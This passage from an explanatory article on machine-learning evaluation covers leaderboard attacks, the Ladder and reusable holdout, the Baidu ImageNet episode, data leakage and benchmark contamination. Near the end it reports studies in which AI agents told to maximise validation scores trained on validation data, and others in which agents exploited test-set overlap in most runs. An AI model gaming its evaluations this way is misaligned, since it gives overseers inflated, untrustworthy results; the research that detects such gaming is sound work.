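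Rounding is a better defence here than against the boosting attack, because this attack depends on small differences between scores.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, can also take many values but is harder to exploit. It is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. In his 2015 paper, Whitehill considers four examples that a classifier scores 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4. An AUC of 0.75 is possible only if the first and third are positive and the others negative, so a single submission reveals every label. A perfect AUC of 1 would reveal less, because three labelings produce it.

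With more examples, an entrant can deduce some labels if the classifier is already very good and the entrant knows the number of positives. Suppose there are 55 positives and 45 negatives, which make 2,475 pairs, and the AUC is 0.985. If one of the seven lowest-scoring examples were positive, it would rank below at least 38 negatives, and those 38 wrong pairs would limit the AUC to 0.9846, so all seven must be negative. The same reasoning shows that the 17 highest-scoring examples are positive. But recovering all the labels by listing every combination that fits the AUC is practical only for very small test sets, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of examples, as Whitehill proved.

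### Baidu's submissions to ImageNet

The best-known case of excessive submissions involved an image classifier built at the Chinese company Baidu, and it did not require anyone to recover labels. Wu, Yan and colleagues described their classifier in *Deep Image* in January 2015. They later reported a top-5 error of 4.58% on the ImageNet challenge, meaning that the correct class was missing from the classifier's five best guesses for 4.58% of test images. Google had reported 4.8% and Microsoft 4.94% in February, according to Enterprise Technology's *Ex-Baidu Researcher Ren Wu Denies Wrongdoing* (2015).

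The ImageNet challenge's test server allowed two submissions a week. On 2 June, ImageNet (2015) reported that the Baidu team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, including more than 40 in five days in March. The organisers explained that a team could use the extra scores to pick the best of many similar models, or to decide which methods to develop further. They judged that Baidu's results might not be comparable with other teams' and asked the company not to submit for 12 months.

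Ren Wu, the team's leader, at first apologised for exceeding the limit. After an internal inquiry, Baidu announced that a team leader had told junior engineers to submit more than twice a week, and it dismissed Wu. Wu told Enterprise Technology that the team had broken no rules. He took the server's notice, "you cannot make more than 2 submissions per week", to apply to each person. By his count, this allowed the paper's five authors about 260 submissions.

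His reading of the rule would explain the total number of submissions, but not the 40 made in five days, because five people could make only ten a week. He admitted that the team had twice exceeded ten. His reading also does not explain why five people needed 30 accounts. In a letter to staff signed by its chief scientist, Andrew Ng, and reposted on an internet forum, Baidu gave two other reasons: junior engineers had heard rumours that other organisations used multiple accounts, and the team specialised in computer systems and did not understand the importance of avoiding overfitting. A commentator, in *AI 'cheating' scandal makes computer science sound like a sport* (2015), suggested that ImageNet could test Wu's explanation by analysing its record of the submissions. The organisers wrote that, to remain neutral, they could not work with any team to interpret its results.

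It is unclear how much the extra submissions helped. With 100,000 test images and an error rate near 4.6%, the standard deviation of a measured error rate is about 0.07 percentage points. If a team submitted 200 equally good models whose errors were independent, the best would appear about 0.18 points better than it was. Baidu's lead over Google was 0.22 points. Variants of one system make many of the same mistakes, so choosing among them would have gained less than 0.18 points. Using the scores to design new versions could have gained more.

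### Submission limits and private test portions

A submission limit reduces k, the number of submissions in the boosting formula. Two submissions a week for 24 weeks allow 48 in total, which on a test set of 4,000 labels would raise a random guesser's reported accuracy to about 53.5%. This assumes that each entrant has one account. With 30 accounts, the same entrant could make 1,440 submissions and reach about 68%. Smaller test sets need a lower limit, because the gain depends on k/n, where n is the number of labels. The limit also slows down honest entrants who have many improvements to try. Whitehill's attack on Kaggle stayed within the limit of five submissions a day.

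Publishing ranks without scores does not keep the answers hidden either. Zheng describes an entrant with two accounts who submits the same list from both, except for one answer. The account that ranks higher has the right answer. The entrant then changes another answer in the better list and submits it from the lower-ranked account, which overtakes the other only if the new answer is also right.

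Kaggle and other contest hosts therefore divide the test labels into a public portion, used for the leaderboard during the contest, and a private portion, used for the final ranking. Blum and Hardt simulated the boosting attack on a contest with 12,000 labels, 4,000 of them public. The attackers did not need to know which labels were public. Their combined answers scored much better than chance on the public labels but only about 50% on the 8,000 private ones.

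The private portion works because no entrant sees a score from it until the contest ends, so the error bound for models fixed in advance applies. For 1,000 final entries and 8,000 private labels, all the scores should be within 2.6 percentage points of the true accuracies with 95% probability. Extra accounts give an entrant more final entries and more chances of a lucky score, but the entrant cannot use them to learn private labels during the contest. The protection does not weaken as entrants make genuine improvements. Its main drawback is the amount of data it needs, since a small private portion may not show which of the leading entries is most accurate.

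The cervical-scan contest's final test set included the 512 images from the first stage, which made up a quarter of the total. Whitehill knew the labels for those images and gave every class equal probability for the rest. He fell to 225th place but still ranked ahead of more than 600 entrants. He recommends ranking contestants only on examples that never contributed to a reported score.

### The Ladder

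A private portion does not make the public leaderboard accurate. Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder to do that by publishing a new score only when it is clearly better than the entrant's previous best. The organisers choose a step size η, and the published loss starts at infinity. For each submission, the program does the following:

1. It computes the loss on the hidden labels.
2. If the loss is lower than the last published value by more than η, it publishes the new loss, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
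3. Otherwise it publishes the old value again.

Suppose η is 0.01 and the published loss is 0.20. A submission with a loss of 0.195 leaves the published loss unchanged, while a submission with a loss of 0.187 changes it to 0.19. When the published loss doesn't change, the entrant cannot tell whether the submission was slightly better than 0.20 or much worse, and so learns almost nothing from most of the random lists in a boosting attack.

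Blum and Hardt measure how far the published value can be from the true loss of the best model submitted so far. They prove that with high probability this leaderboard error is at most of the order of

(log(kn)/n)^(1/3).

A loss between 0 and 1 can fall by steps of η only about 1/η times, so an entrant learns only a short list of when the published score changed and to what value. There are few enough possible lists that Hoeffding's inequality can be applied together to every model an entrant might submit in response, as if each had been fixed in advance. With ordinary scores, the number of possible lists multiplies with every submission.

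The guarantee assumes that scores change at most about 1/η times, so the Ladder hides any real improvement smaller than the step. It also needs a lot of data. Zheng proved a similar bound for an entrant with M accounts and k submissions in total:

P(leaderboard error > η) ≤ exp(−η²n/2 + (M/η + 1)log₂(2k) + 1).

Zheng says that an error of 0.1 requires 1,000 labels and an error of 0.01 requires a million, ignoring constants and logarithms. When those are included, 1,000 submissions from one account require about 25,000 labels to guarantee an error below 0.1 with 95% probability, and about 22 million to guarantee one below 0.01. With ten accounts, the requirement for 0.1 rises to about 220,000. These are worst-case limits, and the attacks Zheng simulated did less damage than the bound permits.

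If an entrant opens a new account for every submission, the Ladder gives no more protection than an ordinary leaderboard, because it always publishes an account's first score. Blum and Hardt also describe a stricter version with one Ladder for each rank on the leaderboard instead of one for each team, so the organisers do not need to know who owns which account.

Choosing η in advance is difficult, so Blum and Hardt also built a parameter-free version. It compares the new submission with the previous best on each example and publishes a score if the average improvement exceeds one standard error. They reran 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle photo-quality contest, and the top ten changed only slightly. That contest had shown little overfitting, so the test suggests that the Ladder does not disrupt an honest ranking but provides little evidence of how well it prevents overfitting.

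The automatic step size creates a weakness because the standard error of the difference between two nearly identical lists is tiny. Correcting one answer lowers the loss by 1/n, which equals the standard error, so the program publishes nothing. But correcting two answers lowers the loss by 2/n, while the standard error is about 1.4/n. Zheng's attack exploits this by swapping a 1 and a 0 in each submission and keeping the swaps that change the published score.

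### Attacks with small samples, and added noise

Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues tested a version of the Ladder on the small data sets common in medicine (*Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*, 2016). They used a simple attack in which an entrant submits one model for each available measurement, such as the thickness of a brain region, then combines the measurements that scored best. The attack failed because the Ladder gives every model after the last improvement the same score.

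In their step-forward attack, the entrant keeps the measurement that caused the last improvement in the published score. The entrant then submits models that combine it with each remaining measurement, again keeps the one that caused the last improvement, and repeats the process. One simulation had 1,000 measurements, about 40 leaderboard examples and no real relationship between the measurements and the outcome. After ten rounds, the published mean squared error was about 0.4, while the expected error on new data was about 1, no better than always predicting the average. Ten rounds take almost 10,000 submissions, so a strict limit on submissions would have prevented this attack. The researchers also found overfitting in Alzheimer's data from 628 people after shuffling the outcomes to remove any real relationship.

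Chaibub Neto and colleagues propose a remedy called LadderBoot, which draws random samples from the leaderboard examples, with repetition, and publishes the average score over those samples. In their simulation, using ten samples added enough noise to hide the useful measurements, but using 100 did not. An entrant can still average out the noise by submitting the same model repeatedly, so the researchers recommend rejecting identical or very similar submissions, or keeping a submission limit as well.

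Hardt's 2017 revision, the Shaky Ladder, adds random noise both to the comparison with the previous best and to any score it publishes. With n test labels, its error shrinks in proportion to n^(−0.4), apart from logarithmic factors, compared with n^(−1/3) for the original. For a million labels, these expressions equal 0.004 and 0.01, though constants also affect the actual error. Hardt proved that no leaderboard can improve on the n^(−1/3) rate if it publishes scores very close to the measured ones, so some such noise is necessary for a faster rate.

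The proof leads to an attack on the original Ladder. Random lists of answers soon stop producing feedback because few of them beat the previous best score. But an entrant who is sure of the answers for some easy images can get them wrong on purpose at first, then correct a few with each submission. The score then keeps improving, so the Ladder keeps publishing it. The entrant can use the published scores to judge the random answers on the other images.

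Hardt simulated only part of this attack, the majority vote with feedback on every list, and found that noise with a standard deviation of 3/√n mostly neutralised it. In his code, that is three times the natural spread of random lists' scores, or about 2.4 percentage points of accuracy for 4,000 labels. By the reasoning behind the boosting formula, this noise would cut the gain after 400 submissions from 10 points to about 3. It could also reorder entrants whose models differ by a point or two. The Shaky Ladder still gives each account its own feedback, so entrants with many accounts remain a problem unless the organisers run one Ladder for each rank.

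### The reusable holdout

In 2015, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues proposed a different use of noise, the reusable holdout, for developers who want to check many models or hypotheses on the same held-out data. Its main algorithm, Thresholdout, compares a model's accuracy on the training set with its accuracy on the held-out set. If the difference is below a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the training accuracy. Otherwise it returns the held-out accuracy with added noise and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops returning results when the budget runs out.

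Suppose the threshold is about 2 percentage points. If a model has 91% training accuracy and 90% held-out accuracy, the developer receives the answer 91% and learns only that the two figures are close. If a second model scores 96% and 90%, the developer receives a noisy version of the 90% and uses up part of the budget. The amount of held-out data needed grows roughly with the square root of the budget, but only with the logarithm of the number of questions. Developers can therefore test very many real improvements, as long as their models do about equally well on the training and held-out sets. Anyone with several accounts must have one budget across all of them, because separate budgets would let that person combine what they learn from each account.

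This arrangement works poorly for many modern neural networks. The CIFAR-10 networks described earlier all did much better on training images than on test images, so every question about them would use up some of the budget. Developers could instead compare the held-out score with the score on a separate validation set, but this would require more data. Contest organisers would also need each entrant's model, because a list of answers for the test images does not show how well the model does on any other set.

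Developers may get some of this protection without using any of these algorithms. If they check a held-out score only to see whether a new model clearly beats the previous best, they are in effect following the Ladder's rule. Blum and Hardt suggest that this may be why repeated use of held-out data sometimes causes little overfitting.

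## How much does ordinary reuse of validation data mislead?

Worst-case bounds can greatly overstate the harm from ordinary reuse of validation data, because they have to allow for someone who designs every submission to extract information. With 400 random submissions, for example, the boosting attack can add about ten points to a leaderboard score without improving any classifier. Researchers usually try ideas that they expect to help on new data, keep the ones that raise the held-out score, and build on them, sometimes for years on the same benchmark.

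Reusing validation data can inflate scores and rank the wrong model first. The hospital group needs an accurate score to know how many cases of pneumonia its classifier will miss, but it can still pick the best of twenty classifiers using a test set that overstates the accuracy of all twenty equally.

### New test sets for old benchmarks

By 2018, researchers had spent years choosing models by their scores on the CIFAR-10 test set. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) built a new test set that matched the original as closely as they could. For a broad range of networks, accuracy was 4 to 10 percentage points lower on the new set than on the original. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) reported drops of 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet.

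The pattern across models suggests that something other than overfitting caused these drops. Developers of later models could learn from more published test scores, so overfitting should have inflated those models' old scores the most, and their lead should have shrunk on the new images. Instead, their lead grew, and the order of the models hardly changed. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test set went with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images. Two classifiers that scored 90% and 92% on the old CIFAR-10 test would therefore differ by about 3.4 points on the new one.

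In 2018, Recht and colleagues concluded that the networks were sensitive to tiny differences between the old and new images. Hoeffding's margin doesn't account for such differences. The hospital group could therefore choose the right classifier and still overestimate its accuracy at another site by several percentage points.

Kaggle contests avoid much of this difficulty because their public and private labels usually come from the same collection. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared public and final rankings in more than a hundred contests. It found little evidence of substantial overfitting, according to *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026).

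*Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes an exception in a physics contest about the Higgs boson, which attracted close to 2,000 participants. One team adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. It led the public leaderboard but finished eighth on the private one. Its results peaked sharply at the chosen settings on the public data but not on the private data.

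Without such a peak, a gap between public and private scores is weaker evidence of overfitting, because one portion of the data may contain harder examples. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) plots both scores over time for contests in which they differed widely, but this explanation could apply there too. In the photo-quality contest that Blum and Hardt reran with the Ladder, losses were slightly higher on the 3,600 public images than on the 8,400 private ones, which is the reverse of what overfitting would produce, and they attributed the difference to chance.

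Reuse may also do little harm because competing models make many of the same mistakes. Suppose two classifiers each have a true accuracy of 90%, and the test set has 10,000 images. If their mistakes were independent, exactly one would be right on 18% of the images, and the difference between their scores would have a standard deviation of 0.42 points. If their mistakes overlap so much that exactly one is right on only 5% of the images, the standard deviation falls to 0.22 points, and chance has less influence on which classifier scores higher. Bertran and colleagues credit this explanation to Mania and colleagues (2019), who proved error bounds that tighten as the models' predictions become more alike.

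### Tuning directly on the test set

Many developers tune hyperparameters on the same data they use for their final results. ImageNet's organisers withhold the official test labels, so researchers usually report accuracy on its validation set. The official example program for PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, tests the network on that set after every epoch and keeps the best version. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) measured how much tuning this way inflates accuracy.

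In each run, they split the data afresh and trained 30 versions of a network with randomly chosen hyperparameters. They then compared the test accuracy of the version that did best on the validation set with that of the version that did best on the test set. They did 30 runs for each of eight networks on each of five data sets, training 36,000 models in all. The table covers three of the data sets, including MNIST-1D, a simplified version of MNIST, and MRPC, which contains sentence pairs labeled by whether they are paraphrases. The ranges show how the averages varied among the eight networks.

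| Data set | Gain from test tuning (points) | Standard deviation between runs (points) | Runs with no gain | Changes in ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | 0.72–1.56 | 1.76–2.54 | 41.2% | None |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.08–0.18 | 0.21–0.29 | 48.3% | None |
| MRPC | 0.99–1.58 | 1.21–1.41 | 12.9% | One neighbouring pair |

In almost all the runs with no gain, the same version was best on both sets. The two remaining language tasks, RTE and CoLA, gave similar results. When Fregonara and colleagues tested the chosen CIFAR-10 settings on 2,000 newly collected images, the test-tuned versions did no better than the validation-tuned ones, apart from random variation.

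They also call the effect statistically significant for all 40 combinations of network and data set, but this is almost automatic because the version with the best test accuracy cannot do worse on the test set than any other. Every run therefore produces a gain or a tie. The size of the gain is more informative. They compare it with the variation between runs, which is reasonable for someone who trains a network once. But averaging over more runs reduces random variation and does not reduce the bias from test tuning. Averaging 30 runs of a CIFAR-10 network would cut a standard deviation of 0.22 points to 0.04, well below that network's gain of 0.11.

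The stable rankings depend on everyone tuning on the same data. With settings tuned on validation data, the best network on MRPC had an accuracy of 86.23%, and the runner-up had 85.96%. If the runner-up's developers alone had tuned on the test set, they would have reported 87.13% and taken first place. The same would have happened on MNIST-1D, but not on CIFAR-10, where the leader was further ahead. This supports Fregonara and colleagues' call for researchers to disclose test tuning, since readers cannot compare two results fairly without knowing how each team chose its settings.

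Random search also chooses each setting without using earlier scores. Developers who study their results before choosing the next experiment could overfit more. Trying 100 settings instead of 30 made little difference for one MNIST-1D network, but that experiment did not replicate many groups working on the same test set for years.

Tuning on test data does far more harm when those data are deliberately chosen to differ from the training data. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) examines VQA-CP, a benchmark of questions about pictures. To penalise models that guess from the wording without using the picture, its designers made common answers in training rare in testing. For example, if most training questions that begin "Is there a" have the answer "yes", most such test questions have the answer "no".

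VQA-CP has no official validation set, so almost all developers chose their models by test score. That favoured models that had learned to reverse the training answers. To demonstrate the problem, researchers built a program that ignored the pictures and picked answers at random, favouring those that were rare in training. It beat the best published results on some types of question. The best settings for validation and test data are likely to differ greatly on VQA-CP, whereas on CIFAR-10 they were often the same, which left little to gain from seeing the test scores.

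### Passing the result on in a short prompt

Bertran and colleagues propose a more general explanation for the modest effects of reuse. A developer may see hundreds of validation scores and still end up with a recipe only a line or two long, such as a type of network, a learning rate and a batch size. If a stranger can rebuild the model from the recipe and the training data, the rebuilt model can depend on the validation set only through the choice of recipe.

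The number of possible recipes then limits the overfitting. Suppose M messages are possible, someone fixes the list before seeing the validation data, and each message leads to one model. With n validation examples, the earlier bound for candidates fixed in advance then gives all M models a margin of

√( ln(2M/δ) / (2n) ).

Researchers can test the idea with AI agents, because a fresh agent remembers nothing of earlier work. Bertran and colleagues used three agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus model. In each of up to several hundred rounds, an explorer changed a training program, trained a model and received its validation score. Each time the score reached a new best, a compressor read the explorer's records and wrote a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens. A reproducer then built a model from the prompt and the training data, with no access to the validation data or the explorer's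 code. One of the 64-token prompts specified which small language model to adapt, the learning rate, the batch size and a few other settings.

They tried this on eight data sets covering census records, synthetic gene-expression data, film-review sentiment, CIFAR-10, ImageNet, image generation, language modelling and human preferences between chatbot answers. The explorers' validation scores stayed close to their scores on a holdout set that no agent saw. With prompts of either length, the reproducers came within 5% of the explorer's validation result, or beat it, at 38 of 41 checkpoints. The failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

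The 5% allowance is generous on some tasks. In a related experiment with equally good results, explorers reached 94.3% accuracy on film reviews and 81.9% on census records. Reproducers with an empty prompt reached 91.1% and 79.2%, which is also within the allowance. The gene-expression task is more convincing because the explorer reached about 75% accuracy, compared with 61.8% for an empty prompt. In a separate language-modelling test, reproducers matched the explorer with a 16-token prompt but did much worse when the prompt was limited to eight tokens.

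The formula also gives wide bounds for prompts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation examples, the bound for a 32-token prompt is about 20 percentage points. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose, because it counts every string of tokens, including nonsense. It also applies only to the reproducer's model, so a close match suggests, but doesn't prove, that the explorer's model did not overfit.

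### One bit of feedback

To get a guarantee for the explorer's own model, they told the explorer only whether each model it submitted had beaten the previous best, whereas the original Ladder publishes a rounded score. They allowed at most 50 submissions and stopped a run after seven improvements.

The explorer's choices could then depend on the validation data only through the sequence of yes-or-no replies. The first submission always counts as an improvement. The other six can fall anywhere among the remaining 49 submissions, so the number of possible histories leading to the seventh improvement is

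C(49, 6) = 13,983,816.

For the jth improvement, the count is N_j = C(49, j − 1). Bertran and colleagues divide the 5% risk of error equally among the seven improvements, which gives a margin of

√( ln(2N_j × 7/0.05) / (2n) ).

With n = 5,000, the first improvement has only one possible history, so the logarithm is ln 280, or 5.6, and the margin is 2.4 percentage points. The seventh has fourteen million possible histories, which raise the logarithm to 22.1 and the margin to 4.7 points. The margin only doubles because it grows with the square root of the logarithm. If the explorer had received 50 exact accuracy scores, each with 5,001 possible values, the same method would give a margin of about 21 points.

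On all eight data sets, explorers with one-bit feedback did as well on the holdout set as explorers with numerical scores, or slightly better. Most useful changes were apparently large enough that the agents did not need to know their exact size. On the five classification tasks, validation and holdout accuracy differed by at most 1.9 points. A formula designed for accuracy scores gives narrower margins of error when accuracy is far from 50%. For the final CIFAR-10 model, the true accuracy should be at most 2.5 points below or 2.0 points above the validation accuracy of 93.9%.

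This guarantee holds even if the explorer is dishonest, provided that the replies are its only source of information about the validation set and that the limits on submissions and improvements are set before the run begins. The formula does not account for the possibility that Claude may have seen public data sets such as CIFAR-10 during training. Bertran and colleagues point out that the agents improved gradually instead of starting with their best model, which is evidence against simple recall, but they recommend newly collected data as a better test.

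### Agents told to maximise the validation score

It also follows from the explanation that if an explorer raises its score by memorising validation examples, a short prompt should not let a reproducer match that score. Bertran and colleagues tested this by giving explorers the validation examples and labels and telling them to maximise validation performance at all costs. They also made overfitting easier on some tasks. For CIFAR-10, they cut the validation set from 5,000 images to 200 and made 10% of the labels wrong.

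The explorers soon trained on the validation data, either by adding it to the training set or by training further on it at the end. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation metric was more than 10% better than the holdout metric. The researchers then gave reproducers 128-token prompts and flagged a checkpoint if the explorer's validation result was more than 5% better than the reproducer's. This test flagged all 38 overfitted checkpoints, a sensitivity of 100%, and passed 58 of the other 64, a specificity of 91%.

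A developer could use this test without a spare holdout set, because it compares two scores on the same validation data. But if only one checkpoint in 100 were overfitted, a specificity of 91% would mean about nine false alarms for each real case. The figures also come from unusually blatant exploitation, so they don't show how well short prompts would detect a bias of one or two points. The 64 "honest" checkpoints are those with a gap of 10% or less, so they could include models that had trained on validation examples and gained little from it.

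### Why agents lose medals by trusting validation scores

Other experiments with AI agents found more damage. *MLE-bench* (2024) tests agents on past Kaggle contests and awards medals according to where they would have finished on the private leaderboard. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Toledo and colleagues (2025) chose each agent's final submission from its candidates by test score instead of validation score, the share of runs that won a medal rose by 9 to 13 percentage points. *ScienceFlow* (2026), which presents another research agent, notes that the gap between validation and test scores can also misdirect the search, since agents use validation scores to decide which candidates to develop further.

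Some of the extra medals reflect luck. If several submissions are equally good, choosing by test score picks the one that happens to suit the test set. Fregonara and colleagues made essentially the same comparison but measured it in accuracy. The two studies' results are closer than they look, because a small difference in accuracy can decide whether an entry wins a medal. If a tenth of the runs finished just below the threshold, a tiny improvement in each would raise the medal rate by ten percentage points.

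Noisy validation scores probably explain part of the remaining difference. In some earlier systems, agents split the data themselves and could use a new split for each candidate. Suppose an agent produces 100 candidates with a true accuracy of 80% and scores each on a different random set of 1,000 examples. Each score has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, so the highest will be around 83.2% by chance. If the agent then finds a candidate with a true accuracy of 82%, it will beat that score only about one time in six, so the agent will usually discard it and continue from a worse one. Scoring every candidate on the same examples removes much of this noise, because no candidate gets an easier set than another.

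Agents that calculate their own scores can also get them wrong. Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe one that had to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, or whether they would call it a tie. Its program stored the correct outcomes as words but gave the scoring function the numbers 0, 1 and 2 as the possible outcomes. The function returned a log-loss of 0, a perfect score, whatever the predictions were, and reported no error. A search that relied on this score would keep that program as its best candidate indefinitely.

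Their agent, AIRA2, uses a procedure called Hidden Consistent Evaluation to prevent both problems. Before the search begins, the system divides the labelled data once, giving 80% to the agent for training. A separate program scores every candidate on another 10%, and the agent sees the score but not the labels. The system uses the last 10% only to choose the final submission. Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran AIRA2 with and without this procedure on 30 contests, three times each. The table shows AIRA2's average percentile rank among the entrants, where 100 means first place.

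| Evaluation | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent scores its own candidates | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Hidden Consistent Evaluation | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

These figures imply gains of 15.0 points at 24 hours and 19.7 at 72 hours, although the paper's text gives 13.0 and 18.4. Choosing the final submission by test score would have added only about four more points at 24 hours. The system also did about as well when it chose the final submission using the scores that had guided the search as when it used the untouched 10%. If agents had badly overfitted the search data, choosing with the untouched data should have worked much better.

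Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy evaluation, not memorisation, caused the decline that earlier researchers had called overfitting. Their evidence against heavy overfitting is good, but the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from removing noise, because Hidden Consistent Evaluation fixes the data split, hides the labels and takes scoring away from the agent at the same time. To separate these effects, they would need to test agents that use one fixed split but still calculate their own scores.

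*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) uses similar protections in a benchmark of 18 research tasks. The agents see only validation scores, and the benchmark software runs the best candidate on the test set once. *FML-bench* measures the gap as the absolute difference between the validation and test improvements. The gap can therefore be large even when the test improvement is the greater of the two, so a large gap would not by itself be evidence of overfitting.

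In their ordinary experiments, Bertran and colleagues also used a fixed validation set and did not let the explorer control the scoring. As with AIRA2 under Hidden Consistent Evaluation, their agents reused validation scores many times with little sign of overfitting. Bertran's agents overfitted badly when they could train on the validation examples, which is a much more direct way to overfit than learning from scores.

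Hambardzumyan and colleagues do not rule out overfitting by agents with more computing power. The guarantee for one-bit feedback also weakens as a search gets longer. If a search had 5,000 submissions and 50 improvements instead of 50 submissions and seven improvements, the margin at the last improvement would grow from 4.7 percentage points to about 17 for the same 5,000 validation examples.

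## How do leaked test data and selective reporting inflate scores?

Bertran and colleagues deliberately gave some of their AI agents the validation examples and labels. In many real projects, a model gets the same advantage without anyone noticing. A scientist may accidentally let test information into the training data while preparing it, or a language model may learn from web pages that contain a benchmark's questions. Someone can also train on test items on purpose. Selective reporting can inflate scores even without a leak, because developers test many versions and publish only the highest score.

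### Accidental leakage in scientific research

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected 22 papers in which researchers from 17 fields reported leakage in their own discipline, affecting 294 studies. By May 2024, their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 studies in 30 fields. They consider such totals a minimum because most reviewers read only the published text, not the code. The totals do not measure how common leakage is across science, since people tend to review fields where they suspect a problem.

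Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types. The examples in the table apply them to the hospital group's data.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| No test set | The developers report accuracy on the training images |
| Joint preparation | They fill in missing patient ages using training and test records together |
| Joint choice of inputs | They pick the most predictive blood tests by looking at all patients |
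| Duplicates | The same X-ray is in both sets |
| Illegitimate input | The classifier sees whether the patient received antibiotics for pneumonia |
| Leakage over time | A model meant to predict future cases trains on later records than those in its test set |
| Dependent samples | Different X-rays of one patient are in both sets |
| Biased test sample | The developers leave borderline cases out of the test set |

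Kapoor and Narayanan count leaving out borderline cases as leakage, even though it gives the model no information about the test set. They include it because, like other forms of leakage, it makes the model appear to perform better than it would on the cases the researchers make claims about.

A study of civil war prediction shows how much preparing training and test data together can affect scores. In 2016, Muchlinski and colleagues reported that a random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees, predicted the outbreak of civil wars far better than logistic regression. Kapoor and Narayanan reran the analysis with and without the leak in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), an earlier version of their paper. The scores are AUCs, where random guessing gives 0.5.

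| Model | Published | Rerun with the leak | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Fearon and Laitin | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Logistic regression, Collier and Hoeffler | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Logistic regression, Hegre and Sambanis | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Random forest | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.64 |

Muchlinski and colleagues' test set was missing more than 95% of its values, including every value for 70 of the 90 variables. They filled the gaps with a program that used the training data, the test data and the outcomes to be predicted. If a test record was marked as peaceful, the program gave it values typical of peaceful countries. The random forest benefited most because it can learn that peaceful records fall within a narrow range of values, whereas logistic regression can only learn that risk rises or falls with a variable.

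Kapoor and Narayanan reproduced the effect in a simulation with 2,000 cases and one predictor, a random number with 1 added if there was a war. Without leaked data, no classifier could be right more than about 69% of the time. If 95% of the predictor's values were missing, that limit would fall to 51%, because nearly every answer would be a guess. But when they filled the gaps as the 2016 study had, accuracy rose as they deleted more values.

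The corrected AUC of 0.64 is not a reliable estimate of how well a random forest can predict civil wars. Kapoor and Narayanan had to use a different program to fill in the missing values, and they do not endorse testing on data that are 95% missing. But the correction removes the published evidence that the random forest was better. Two earlier critiques missed the error, which was still in the revised code that the study's researchers released in reply.

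Four of the 12 civil war studies that Kapoor and Narayanan could check had leakage, and only those four claimed an advantage for complex models. One of them, a 2019 study by Kaufman and colleagues, used inputs that included variables recording whether a war was taking place. Correcting this and several smaller errors reduced the best-known complex model's accuracy from 99.0% to 97.4%. This overturned the result, because predicting that each country would repeat the previous year's outcome was 97.5% accurate.

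Leaks can also influence which methods people choose. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, created artificial prediction tasks in which training and test records came from the same sources, such as the same users or devices. Each record's target was

target = part predictable from the inputs + offset of its source + noise.

A model can estimate a familiar source's offset by averaging its training targets, but it cannot do this for a new source. Suppose the standard deviation is 2 for the offsets and 1 for the noise. A model that predicts only from the inputs has a typical error of about 2.2. Looking up the offsets cuts this to nearly 1 on a leaky test set, which shares sources with the training set, but does not reduce the error on new sources. Anyone who compares methods on that test set will therefore prefer the lookup. Prasad and colleagues asked seven AI agents to maximise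 the test score, and automated judges found that the final solution exploited the overlap in 82.5% of cases.

### Paraphrased and translated test questions

Language models learn from so much text that nobody can read it all for test questions, so developers use filters that look for exact matches. GPT-3's developers treated any shared sequence of 13 words as contamination, and GPT-4's used 50 shared characters. These filters miss reworded questions. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a school arithmetic problem about ducks that "lay 16 eggs per day". In the paraphrase, the ducks produce 16 eggs each day and the calculation is unchanged.

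Yang and colleagues used a language model to reword benchmark questions, and reworded them again whenever an overlap filter flagged the result. They then trained 13-billion-parameter models on the reworded questions.

| Benchmark | Training questions | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple-choice knowledge | English paraphrases | 54.8% | 85.9% |
| MMLU | Chinese translations | 54.8% | 80.9% |
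| GSM-8K, school mathematics | English paraphrases | 28.7% | 95.3% |
| HumanEval, Python programming | Reworded Python solutions | 36.0% | 81.1% |
| HumanEval | Solutions translated into C | 36.0% | 48.2% |

On HumanEval, the small model trained on reworded Python scored higher than GPT-4's 67.0%. These gains come from very heavy exposure. For MMLU, for example, the models made 16 training passes over the reworded test set. A question that appears only once among billions of web pages would presumably raise scores much less.

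The same researchers tested filters on 100 reworded pairs and 100 unrelated pairs from each of three MMLU subjects. A filter that looked for ten shared words caught none of the paraphrases or translations, partly because the researchers had discarded paraphrases that an overlap filter could catch. It also flagged some unrelated pairs, because multiple-choice questions often share answer options such as "True, False". If the filter caught every exact copy of the algebra questions, its score on that test implies about 16 false alarms per 100 unrelated pairs.

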